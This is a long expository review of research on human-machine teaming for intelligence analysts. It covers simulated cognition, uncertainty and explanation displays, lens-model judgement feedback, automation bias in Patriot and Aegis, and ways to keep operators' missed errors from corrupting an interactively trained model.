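Simulating an intelligence analyst's whole job is much harder than simulating a few clicks. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Humans and Machines Working Together with Big Data*, Peter Pirolli of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition described ICArUS, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The programme modelled how people make sense of geospatial intelligence to predict their performance and biases. Pirolli said a standard model of cognition had emerged for limited, fairly well-defined tasks. But intelligence tasks are often poorly defined, and they change as the data and the enemy's tactics change.

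The US Air Force is still working on such models. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) lists "Digital Models of Cognition" as a core research area, with projects on decision-making and on modelling how people use several senses. The same division asks F-22 and F-16 pilots about their workload and stress after simulated missions, partly to estimate their spare mental capacity. Researchers could also check a simulated pilot against those answers, although the laboratory doesn't describe doing this.

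### When the simulated person doesn't match the expert

The main objection to modelled feedback is that a generic simulated person may behave quite differently from a particular expert. An analyst who has studied one harbour for ten years knows where to look, but a simulated person who scans it from left to right does not, and might spend the most time on the parts the analyst finds easiest. Scheueman and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their simulation used only one way of scanning a curve, and they suggest building a more realistic one from eye-tracking data.

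Visual search experiments show how large the mismatch can be. Nyamsuren and Taatgen compared a simulated person's reaction times with those of real people in two earlier experiments. The task was to find a red rectangle among green rectangles and red ovals. For a display of 30 objects with no red rectangle, their figures imply that the simulated person would take about 2.9 seconds to give up, while real people would take about 2.4 seconds in one experiment and only 0.9 in the other. The experiments may have differed in their displays as well as their participants, but a simulation that fits one group fairly well can still be about three times too slow for another.

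Researchers can calibrate the simulation to an individual analyst by having her work through a short set of examples, then adjusting the simulation until it behaves more like her. Suppose it predicts that three images will take 2, 3 and 4 seconds to check, and she takes 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. She takes 60% of the predicted time on each image, so the researchers can multiply the simulation's times by 0.6. If images like the second one arrived every 2 seconds, the original simulation would wrongly predict that she could not keep up.

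However, adjusting the speed would have made no difference in the threshold experiment. Standard naive Bayes gives the same answers if every scan time shrinks by the same proportion, because it uses only their relative sizes. The simulation would have to fit the user's strategy as well as their speed, matching where they looked and in what order.

Zhang (2015) lists work with Hornof on individual cognitive models, including a method that uses evolutionary algorithms to find a model's settings from recordings such as gaze paths. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (2020), from the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University, points to promising research on automatically building models of expert analysts from small samples of their behaviour.

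Calibrating the model to the order in which an analyst looks at things requires an eye tracker for at least one session, though she would not have to wear sensors every day. A short session may also supply too little data, which may have been the problem with Anders and colleagues' personal workload classifiers. A compromise is to start with simulated people and then adjust the model using a small amount of real data. *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions* reports large improvements from this method on two standard tests of predicting people's choices. A tool for analysts could likewise start with a generic simulated person and adapt to each user over the first few days.

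A calibrated simulation can still go out of date as the analyst gains experience, changes her methods and gets tired. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, expect future versions of the architecture to include emotions and physiology, which suggests that a standard simulated analyst would not tire over a night shift. Until the architecture includes these, the software would still need some information from the real analyst, such as her response to an occasional repeated image or a press of the "too much" button.

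## What the machine tells the operator: uncertainty, reasons and judgement feedback

Workload ratings, body signals and simulated eye movements carry information from the operator to the machine. A tool can also give information to the operator, such as how uncertain each guess is, which features the model relied on, or how she has been weighing the evidence. Ideally, she would then check only the guesses that need checking. In several experiments, though, displays like these changed how much people trusted the machine without making them better at catching its mistakes.

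### Colouring the doubtful boxes

GRAIT uses its uncertainty estimates to set the size of a batch, but a tool could also show them to the operator. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested this with 120 online workers, who corrected boxes that a detector had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in photographs of roads. Each worker had 15 images, five each of easy, medium and difficult, in a session of about 20 minutes.

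Half the workers saw ordinary boxes, and the other half saw boxes with coloured borders, ranging from blue where the detector's confidence in the position was high to red where it was low. The colour represented an average for all four edges, so a red border didn't show which edge was wrong.

The researchers measured quality by overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 100%.

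| Boxes | Overlap with the correct boxes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 86.9% | – |
| Corrected without colours | 88.28% | 26.69 s |
| Corrected with colours | 88.98% | 24.76 s |

The colours raised the overlap from 88.28% to 88.98%, a very small gain in absolute terms. For a box that is the right size but too far to one side, this means moving it by less than half a pixel for every 100 pixels of width, which an analyst counting vehicles would never notice. The gain is larger relative to what the workers contributed, since they improved the detector's boxes by 1.38 points without the colours and 2.08 with them. The colours would save about 32 minutes over 1,000 images, out of nearly seven and a half hours.

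The statistical evidence is also a little weak. When the researchers controlled for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, the gain fell to 0.40 points and was no longer significant, although it persisted on the medium and difficult images. The time saving was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the expected direction. The colours probably help somewhat with hard images, but whether they save time is less certain.

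Workers who saw the colours edited more of the uncertain boxes and fewer of the certain ones, while workers without them tended to do the opposite. This helps only if the colours are right. At Johnson Lake, where the uncertainty estimates were too low, many of the misplaced points would have been a reassuring blue. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues had adjusted their detector's estimates against labelled images beforehand, which a tool starting without labelled images can't do, and they warn that poor early estimates could mislead people. They also didn't retrain the detector on the corrected boxes, so nobody knows whether the 0.7-point improvement in the labels would produce a better model.

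### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is. An operator with calibrated trust relies on the machine when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting right advice "disuse".

Knowing the machine's average accuracy doesn't help an analyst tell which of its guesses are right. Suppose a model gets 80 guesses out of 100 right, and an analyst who knows this accepts 80 of them at random. Her overall trust matches the model's accuracy, but on average she accepts 16 of the 20 wrong guesses and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones.

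Researchers can measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "The system performs reliably", asking them to estimate the machine's accuracy, or recording which pieces of advice they accept. A rating alone can't show whether trust is calibrated, because a higher rating is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it. When researchers measure trust also matters. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that most studies give a questionnaire only at the end. In its experiment, 75 people did a memory task with the help of an aid, and the aid's failures shifted their trust more than its successes did.

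Two figures summarise what people accept. Let *H* be the share of right advice they accept and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]/2

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means they lean towards agreeing, whether or not the advice is right.

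Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used these measures in a task they designed with advice from Australian Defence. For each mission, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label saying that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers told them meant 90% and 60% respectively.

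The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did respond to them. When advice was labelled highly confident, students accepted more of the right advice (91% instead of 87%) but caught fewer mistakes (64% instead of 74%). The lack of overall benefit may be partly because even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so a student with nothing else to go on should still have accepted it. The label could help only by showing students which advice to check, and only if they could then find the mistakes.

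Reasons helped more. Each student did 100 missions with little explanation and 100 with charts showing how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. These are the results for students who had no confidence labels:

| Measure | Little explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
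| *d′* | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| *c* | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

With advice that is right three-quarters of the time, these figures mean that correct choices rose from about 82% to nearly 87%. Almost all of this improvement came from accepting more good advice. The aid's mistakes were visible in the charts, as a missing symbol or a wrong number, but the students still caught no more of them, which is rather disappointing for an analyst whose main job is to catch errors. The same students had averaged 84% in practice missions with no aid, so the aid with little explanation seems to have made them faster but no more accurate.

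### Correcting the model's reasons

The students could only accept or reject the aid's advice. In explanatory interactive learning, the user can also correct the reasons behind it. Michael and colleagues took the idea from a 2019 paper by Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting, and it adds a step to the usual cycle:

1. The model makes a guess.
2. The software shows which features influenced the guess most.
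3. The analyst corrects the guess, the reasons or both.
4. The model retrains so that it relies less on the features she rejected.

This can expose a model that reaches correct answers for the wrong reason. At Johnson Lake, an analyst who confirmed the points in the first three images would have reinforced the classifier's reliance on position. If the software had shown her that reliance, she could have objected before the lake shrank.

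In the example that Michael and colleagues proposed but didn't build, the operator replies that historic position "is not as important as color". The software then has to turn that reply into a change in the model.

With a nearest-neighbour classifier like GRAIT's, it could change how much each feature counts towards the distance between two pixels:

distance = √(*w*ₚ*p*² + *w*ₖ*k*²)

where *p* is the difference in position, *k* is the difference in colour, and *w*ₚ and *w*ₖ are their weights. Suppose the new image has a sandy pixel where there used to be water, and the classifier copies the label of the nearest stored pixel. Both weights start at 1, and the analyst's comment lowers *w*ₚ to 0.25.

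| Stored pixel | *p* | *k* | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, almost the same place | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Dry ground, somewhere else | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The classifier initially mislabels the sand because the nearest stored pixel is water. After the comment, the nearest stored pixel is dry ground. One comment could correct a whole batch, while the analyst would otherwise have to drag eight points. It would also change the uncertainty estimates, because they depend on the same distances.

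However, she doesn't say in her comment how much less position should count. The software could try several weights for position and keep the one that best fits the points she has placed on the new image, but she would have to place a few first.

Many models have no weights that software can adjust so directly. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, describe a method that uses extra training examples instead. For the lake, the software would copy labelled pixels, give the copies random positions, and keep their colours and labels. Position would then no longer predict water for a model trained on the copies. Honeycutt and colleagues report that earlier work found this method can improve a model's accuracy and explanations compared with ordinary active learning.

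Explanations of a complicated model often come from a second, simpler model that approximates it. An analyst who corrects such an explanation may therefore be correcting a reason that the original model never used.

### Tests with users

Honeycutt and colleagues ran three experiments on how giving feedback affects people's impressions of a system. In the first, 107 online workers reviewed 90 images in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. Some workers only marked each result right or wrong, while others also fixed the boxes. The researchers told some workers that the system was learning from their answers, but its accuracy was always 80%.

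The workers who fixed boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. The paper's abstract says that fixing boxes also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. Being told that the system was learning made no significant difference either. On average, people's estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the last.

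The other two experiments were closer to explanatory interactive learning. The software classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced its choice. Some participants could change the highlighted words. Being able to change the words had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy, but participants in all groups thought the software was improving even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

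Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference arises because a face is either there or not, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which words matter. That is plausible, though the tasks also differed in other ways. In both cases, people's impressions changed while the accuracy stayed the same, so an analyst's sense that her corrections are working is poor evidence that they are. A tool could instead measure the model's accuracy on the same set of labelled images after each update and show her the score.

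Letting people correct a model's reasons has not clearly improved their decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), users could correct the concepts (features people can recognise) on which a model had based its answer. Task accuracy did not improve significantly, and the corrections sometimes led users to trust the model too much. Among non-experts, accuracy rose only for those who had the less accurate model. The group of experts was too small to support a conclusion.

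*This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, tested whether people trust a tool more if they have trained it themselves, as defence researchers have hoped. The study had 40 participants in two groups. One group trained a small ground vehicle's behaviour in a computer game, and the other used the game only to learn what the vehicle could do. The first group spent significantly longer on the game, but the two groups showed no significant difference in signs of trust during a live task afterwards.

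Some explanations raise trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people reported more trust when they could explore how a different input would have changed the answer than when they saw a fixed explanation. According to the study, people also tolerate more errors when a process seems open and lets them take part. That tolerance could be dangerous in an analyst checking targets, though the study presents it as a benefit. *Model Science* (2025) cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations sometimes made decisions worse by persuading people to follow a model that was wrong.

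### The lens model

Judgement feedback tells operators about their own reasoning. It usually relies on the lens model, in which researchers predict both a person's judgements and the truth from the same pieces of information, called cues. Suppose an analyst estimates how far a ship has sailed from its speed, the hours since its last sighting and the state of the sea. Researchers fit one equation that predicts her estimates from these cues and another that predicts the true distances. Comparing the equations shows where her judgement goes wrong.

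The lens model equation breaks her accuracy into parts:

*r* = *G* · *Rₑ* · *Rₛ* + *C* · √(1 − *Rₑ*²) · √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

- *r* is achievement, the correlation between her judgements and the truth.
- *G* is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high when she weighs the cues as she should.
- *Rₑ* is predictability, or how well the cues can predict the truth at all.
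- *Rₛ* is consistency, or how closely her judgements follow her own equation.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is above zero if she knows something useful that the equations miss.

If *G* = 0.9, *Rₑ* = 0.8, *Rₛ* = 0.7 and *C* = 0, then *r* = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. Perfect weights would raise this only to 0.56, while perfect consistency would raise it to 0.72. This analyst already knows roughly what matters and would gain more from applying that knowledge the same way every time. Even with both, she could not do better than 0.80, because the cues don't fully determine the answer.

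Now suppose *C* is 0.3, perhaps because she has read reports that aren't among the cues. The second part of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.13, and *r* rises to 0.63. *Inferring rule-based strategies in dynamic judgment tasks* describes an extreme case from a simulated naval combat centre, where the top scorer had a *C* of 1 because they used knowledge that the linear equation didn't capture. A display that prompted such an operator to follow the equation more closely might well make their judgements worse.

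Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. They estimated that replacing people with the equations fitted to their own judgements would raise average achievement to 0.64, because an equation weighs the same information the same way every time. A model that learns from an analyst might outperform her for the same reason, as long as her mistakes are mostly random.

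### Feedback for naval analysts and air defence

In air defence, consistency seems to matter at least as much as knowledge. *Modeling and analysis of a dynamic judgment task* (Bisantz, Kirlik and colleagues, 2000) found that people in a simulated command centre weighed the cues in similar ways, and that the better performers mainly applied their strategy more consistently. A later chapter, *Knowledge versus Execution in Dynamic Judgment Tasks* (Bisantz, Kirlik and colleagues, 2012), describes a simulation of the job of a ship's anti-air warfare coordinator, and attributes the gap between high and low performers partly to knowledge as well. Telling people the right weights won't help much if they already know them, so the 2000 study also recommends training in consistency.

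The most relevant test of judgement feedback is in *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on the Performance of Intelligence Analysts* (Krotow, 1992). Krotow recruited 24 active-duty US Navy personnel with experience of intelligence or similar analysis. They read sets of messages about a suspected drug-smuggling ship and estimated which map square it was in. The cues were the ship's type and speed, the time since the last contact, the weather, and how close the Cuban navy was.

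After committing to their estimates, twelve analysts could see only the ship's actual position. The other twelve could also see the weights they had been giving each cue, the answers they would have given if they had been consistent, and the true weights. They could then revise their estimates before looking at the actual positions. An analyst who was worrying about the Cuban navy, for example, could discover that it had almost no bearing on the ship's position.

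| Measure | Actual positions only | With judgement feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (*r*) | 0.658 | 0.841 |
| Consistency (*Rₛ*) | 0.811 | 0.914 |
| Matching (*G*) | 0.717 | 0.967 |

These are large differences, and the participants did this kind of work for a living. But the thesis has statistical errors. It gives p < 0.0001 for the difference in achievement, while the test result beside it corresponds to p of about 0.06. The averages and standard deviations imply p of about 0.01, so the difference is probably real. The first group's averages also don't fit the thesis's version of the lens model equation, which leaves out *C*. Under that equation, achievement should not be higher than matching times consistency, which is only 0.58.

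The bigger problem is that the second group could look up the rule that generated the answers. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learn more when they receive information about the task, such as the true weights. They found no evidence that people benefit from seeing outcomes or only their own weights. *Effects of cognitive feedback components* (1994) likewise found that information about the task was necessary for improvement, and that how it was displayed made little difference. Krotow's analysts may therefore have improved mostly because they could see the true weights.

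In real intelligence work, someone has to estimate those weights from past cases with known answers. This is feasible for shorelines, and perhaps for ships that the navy later finds, but much harder for an enemy's intentions. Consistency is easier to report because software can calculate it without the correct answers.

### Showing how a decision aid judges

The lens model can describe a machine as well as a person. Suppose two aids identify aircraft from cues with a predictability of 0.8. The first has perfect consistency but a matching of only 0.6, because it underweights altitude. The second has perfect matching but a consistency of 0.6. Both score 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8), so they identify aircraft equally well. An operator who knows this about the first aid can allow for altitude herself, but the second aid's errors are random, so she can only rely on it less.

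Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, gave participants cognitive feedback about a decision aid in an aircraft identification task and varied the aid's quality. Participants who received the feedback performed significantly better than those who did not, and could make up for a poor aid. Their trust also followed the aid's quality more closely. This is better evidence of calibration than a higher trust rating, because a display that merely raised confidence would have raised it for the poor aid too.

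The benefit may not carry over to a model that learns during the task. An operator can learn how a fixed aid behaves, but a shoreline classifier may weigh colour and position differently after every batch. The software would have to keep updating its description, and the analyst would have to notice when it changed.

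## When operators miss errors and the model learns from them

GRAIT and the software in Tegen and colleagues' picture-labelling experiment both learn from guesses the user doesn't change, as if she had confirmed them. Neither program distinguishes a guess she checked from one she overlooked, so a single missed error can cause more errors later.

### How false labels build up

Suppose a tool shows an analyst 100 guesses, 10 of them wrong, and she corrects seven of the errors. The model then trains on 97 right labels and three false ones. A classifier can usually tolerate that many false labels if they are scattered at random, but they probably won't be, because people tend to miss errors that look right.

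Suppose an analyst misses three errors, all strips of ploughed field that the model labelled as vehicle tracks, and the model learns from them. A nearest-neighbour classifier like GRAIT's, with *K* set to 3, could then label the next similar field as a track by three votes to none, and its uncertainty estimate would be low because the neighbours agree. A tool that shows only uncertain predictions would not show the analyst that field, so the analyst would get no second chance to correct the error.

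For a type of object that the model always gets wrong at first, the outcome depends on whether the analyst catches more than half of the errors. If she catches a share *v*, and the classifier later takes a majority vote of three of her labels, the chance that the majority is right is *v*³ + 3*v*²(1 − *v*). That is 78% when *v* is 0.7, but only 35% when *v* is 0.4. With more votes, the 78% rises and the 35% falls, so if an analyst misses most errors of one type, the model gets worse at that type as she labels more.

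She may also check less carefully as the model improves. In this invented example, each round has 100 guesses:

| Round | Wrong guesses | Share caught | Corrected | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1 | 3 |

The model's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but three errors still get through in every round, so the finished work is no better. Some evidence suggests that vigilance does fall like this. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

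Missed errors also distort the tool's estimate of its own accuracy. In round 4, software that counted corrections would estimate the error rate at 1% when it was really 4%. Under GRAIT's limit of two expected errors, it would show 200 points at once, and about eight would be wrong. The closed-loop method that Bishof and colleagues tested has the same weakness because it adjusts its confidence from the user's marks.

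Analysts who distrust the model also create false labels when they change correct guesses. In the first round 90 guesses are correct, so an analyst who changes one in 30 of them adds three more false labels.

Tegen and colleagues' experiment with overloaded volunteers is the closest evidence that false labels harm a real model. But the false labels in that experiment came from time pressure, not from misplaced trust in a model that had become good.

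### Automation bias in national security tasks

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. An image analyst would make the first by leaving a false vehicle box in place, and the second by failing to add a box the model missed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, where a person rejects a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

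*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

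Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while a lot makes them more discerning.

However, their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to take advice, so much of this switching may have been sensible, but an analyst with years of training is in a different position.

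Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Defense One (2026) reports that they were less than half as likely to trust mistaken advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. The new result suggests that military personnel and the public differ at this task, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect.

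The comparison between cadets and the public doesn't establish that military training explains the difference. The cadets were volunteers from a US academy, 45% of those invited, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public had also answered at least about two years earlier, when fewer people had used chatbots. Cadets are also future officers who have done little of the routine work that might make an experienced analyst less attentive.

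The best recent evidence from military personnel suggests that they distrust algorithmic advice. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion, which is an improvement only if the advice people then accepted was right.

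These results are compatible, because people may resist a machine that recommends a strike likely to kill civilians and still accept its 400th box around a lorry without checking it. Routine labelling is closer to the second case, so the Israeli result offers little reassurance about the labels a model would learn from.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can track aircraft and missiles and, in their most automatic modes, fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army and Navy used them.

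Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, partly because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of practising judgement. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved misidentified coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but this added little protection.

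The Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one.

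We can't tell from two histories how much of this was due to doctrine. A Pentagon review of Patriot found a series of human and machine failures, and the Navy manual was written after the shootdown and may partly reflect its lessons. But together the two histories are a good argument against treating either human control or automation as the safe default.

Neither system learned from its operators. If they had, the Patriot crew's confirmation would have taught one model that a coalition aircraft was hostile, and the Vincennes crew's mistaken correction would have taught the other that an airliner was a fighter. Both errors soon became known, so someone could have removed the false labels, but when an operator dismisses a mine as a fish trap, the error may never be discovered.

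### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

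| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| – where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| – where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, teams did worse in decision tasks, where people choose among set options, and seemed to do better in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The gain in creation tasks was not statistically significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Accepting or rejecting a vehicle detection is a decision task, while drafting an intelligence report is closer to creation.

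Two tasks from one of the experiments show why relative skill matters. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

This could be a problem for interactive learning. A tool that starts with no labelled examples is worse than the analyst at first, and teams tended to gain when the person was better than the tool. If the tool learns well, it may eventually become better than her, and her changes could then make the work worse. The analysis compares separate experiments and doesn't follow any tool as it overtakes its user, so this prediction is untested.

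Newer results still show a loss for human-AI teams. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that teams were catching up. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also tested AI alone, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

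AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) was not statistically significant.

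Where defence policy requires a person, it may be enough for a human-machine team to outperform people working alone. But if the machine would have done better by itself, the person is there for accountability, and the organisation should not count her as a check on quality.

### Why most experiments test advice

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Many real tools work this way, and the setup is convenient to study because every participant can use the same model and sessions can be short. If the model learns from participants, each one ends up with a different model, so "AI alone" no longer has a single score. Researchers also need enough sessions for the learning to show.

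Even the participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies included such feedback, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

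With feedback, teams tended to do a little better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = 0.12). Without it, they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones to believe. However, the +0.30 figure rests on only 24 results, and no study had randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

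Analysts, too, often get no feedback on whether they were right, because the true answer may be secret, late or unknown. Experiments without such feedback may therefore be a fair guide to analysts' work, even if they underestimate what a better-designed team could do.

### The reliability–oversight paradox

Lauri Vasankari (2026), a former naval officer, describes a more basic difficulty in his University of Turku dissertation, *War Machine Learning*. Armed forces will field an AI system only if it seems highly reliable, but people who think a system is reliable stop checking it properly. He calls this the "reliability–oversight paradox". An operator who checks everything slows the system until it has little advantage, while one who defers to it is a gatekeeper in name only and takes the blame when something goes wrong.

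He proposes that people support the system instead of overseeing it. The operator would stop second-guessing each output and supply context that the machine lacks. An image analyst might enter a report that a farmer ploughed a field yesterday, or warn that a sensor was faulty. Vasankari sets out three steps for adopting AI on these terms:

1. Accept that human attention and understanding are limited.
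2. Compare the system with what people achieve now, not with perfection.
3. Judge it by its results more than by how it reaches them.

This argument rests on policy, ethics and past incidents rather than an experiment. The division of labour fits the pattern in *AutoAnalysis* and would use an expert's time better than hours of confirming boxes. Comparing AI with real human performance is also sensible, since people make plenty of mistakes.

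Someone still has to check a learning model's labels. If the analyst supplies only context, wrong guesses could enter the training data without any review. Judging by results is also hard when nobody knows the right answer, which is common in intelligence work. Vasankari's proposal therefore works best alongside a separate check on a sample of the outputs. This gives the model some reliable labels without requiring the analyst to oversee it constantly.

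### Ways to keep false labels out

The cheapest remedy is to stop treating every untouched guess as certainly right. Let *e* be the model's estimated chance of error for a guess and *v* the share of errors the analyst catches. If she never changes a right guess, the chance that an untouched guess is wrong is

*e*(1 − *v*)/[*e*(1 − *v*) + 1 − *e*]

With *v* at 0.7, an untouched guess that began with a 50% chance of error still has a 23% chance of being wrong, and one that began at 2% has about a 0.6% chance. The software could use these figures as soft labels, so that doubtful guesses have less effect on training. It could also leave out guesses that were on screen too briefly for anyone to check. This depends on good uncertainty estimates, so it would not have helped much at Johnson Lake.

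The tool needs a value for *v*, the share of wrong guesses an analyst catches, and can estimate it by planting wrong guesses whose correct answers are already known. If an analyst catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is about 70%, so if she corrects seven real errors, the model probably made about ten. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 50% to 90%. Narrowing that range to 10 percentage points either side takes about 80 planted errors, or 1,600 guesses if five in every 100 are planted.

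Planted errors might also keep her alert, in line with Lyell and Coiera's finding on aids of varying accuracy. The tool could show her afterwards which ones she missed, giving her some of the feedback that Berger and colleagues found lacking. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the software must remove them from the report and the training data.

Double labelling, in which two analysts label the same data independently, can reduce missed errors. If each analyst catches 70% of ten errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.9 on average (10 × 0.3²), compared with three for one analyst. The improvement is much smaller if both analysts tend to miss the same errors. If neither can spot two of the ten and each catches seven of the other eight, about 2.1 still get through on average. Double labelling also doubles the work, so it makes more sense for a sample,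 or for labels that will train a model many analysts share.

The tool also has to allow for honest disagreement, as the researchers did with the surf line at Duck.

An analyst who marks an image before seeing the model's guess can't be influenced by it. Doing this for every item gives up most of the time saving, but in the earlier example of 100 buildings, drawing boxes around only ten of them first would add about 40 seconds to the 200 seconds of checking.

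There is little evidence that it helps to record an operator's answer before showing them the model's advice. Horowitz and Kahn did this, but they had no group that saw the advice straight away, so their experiment can't show whether the order matters. Many participants still changed their minds after seeing the advice. The software should therefore keep the first answer as a separate label and send disagreements to a second analyst.

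**Weighting labels by reviewer accuracy.** When several people label the same item, a standard method gives each vote a weight of ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is that person's accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% reviewer outvotes two 60% reviewers. The formula assumes that there are two possible answers and that reviewers make mistakes independently.

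The evidence in *Crowd-PrefRL* for weighting people's feedback by their reliability came from simulated people. With real specialists, overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of reliability. A submarine expert may score poorly on lorries and still be the only person who recognises a rare sonar contact, so each person's weight should depend on the type of item.

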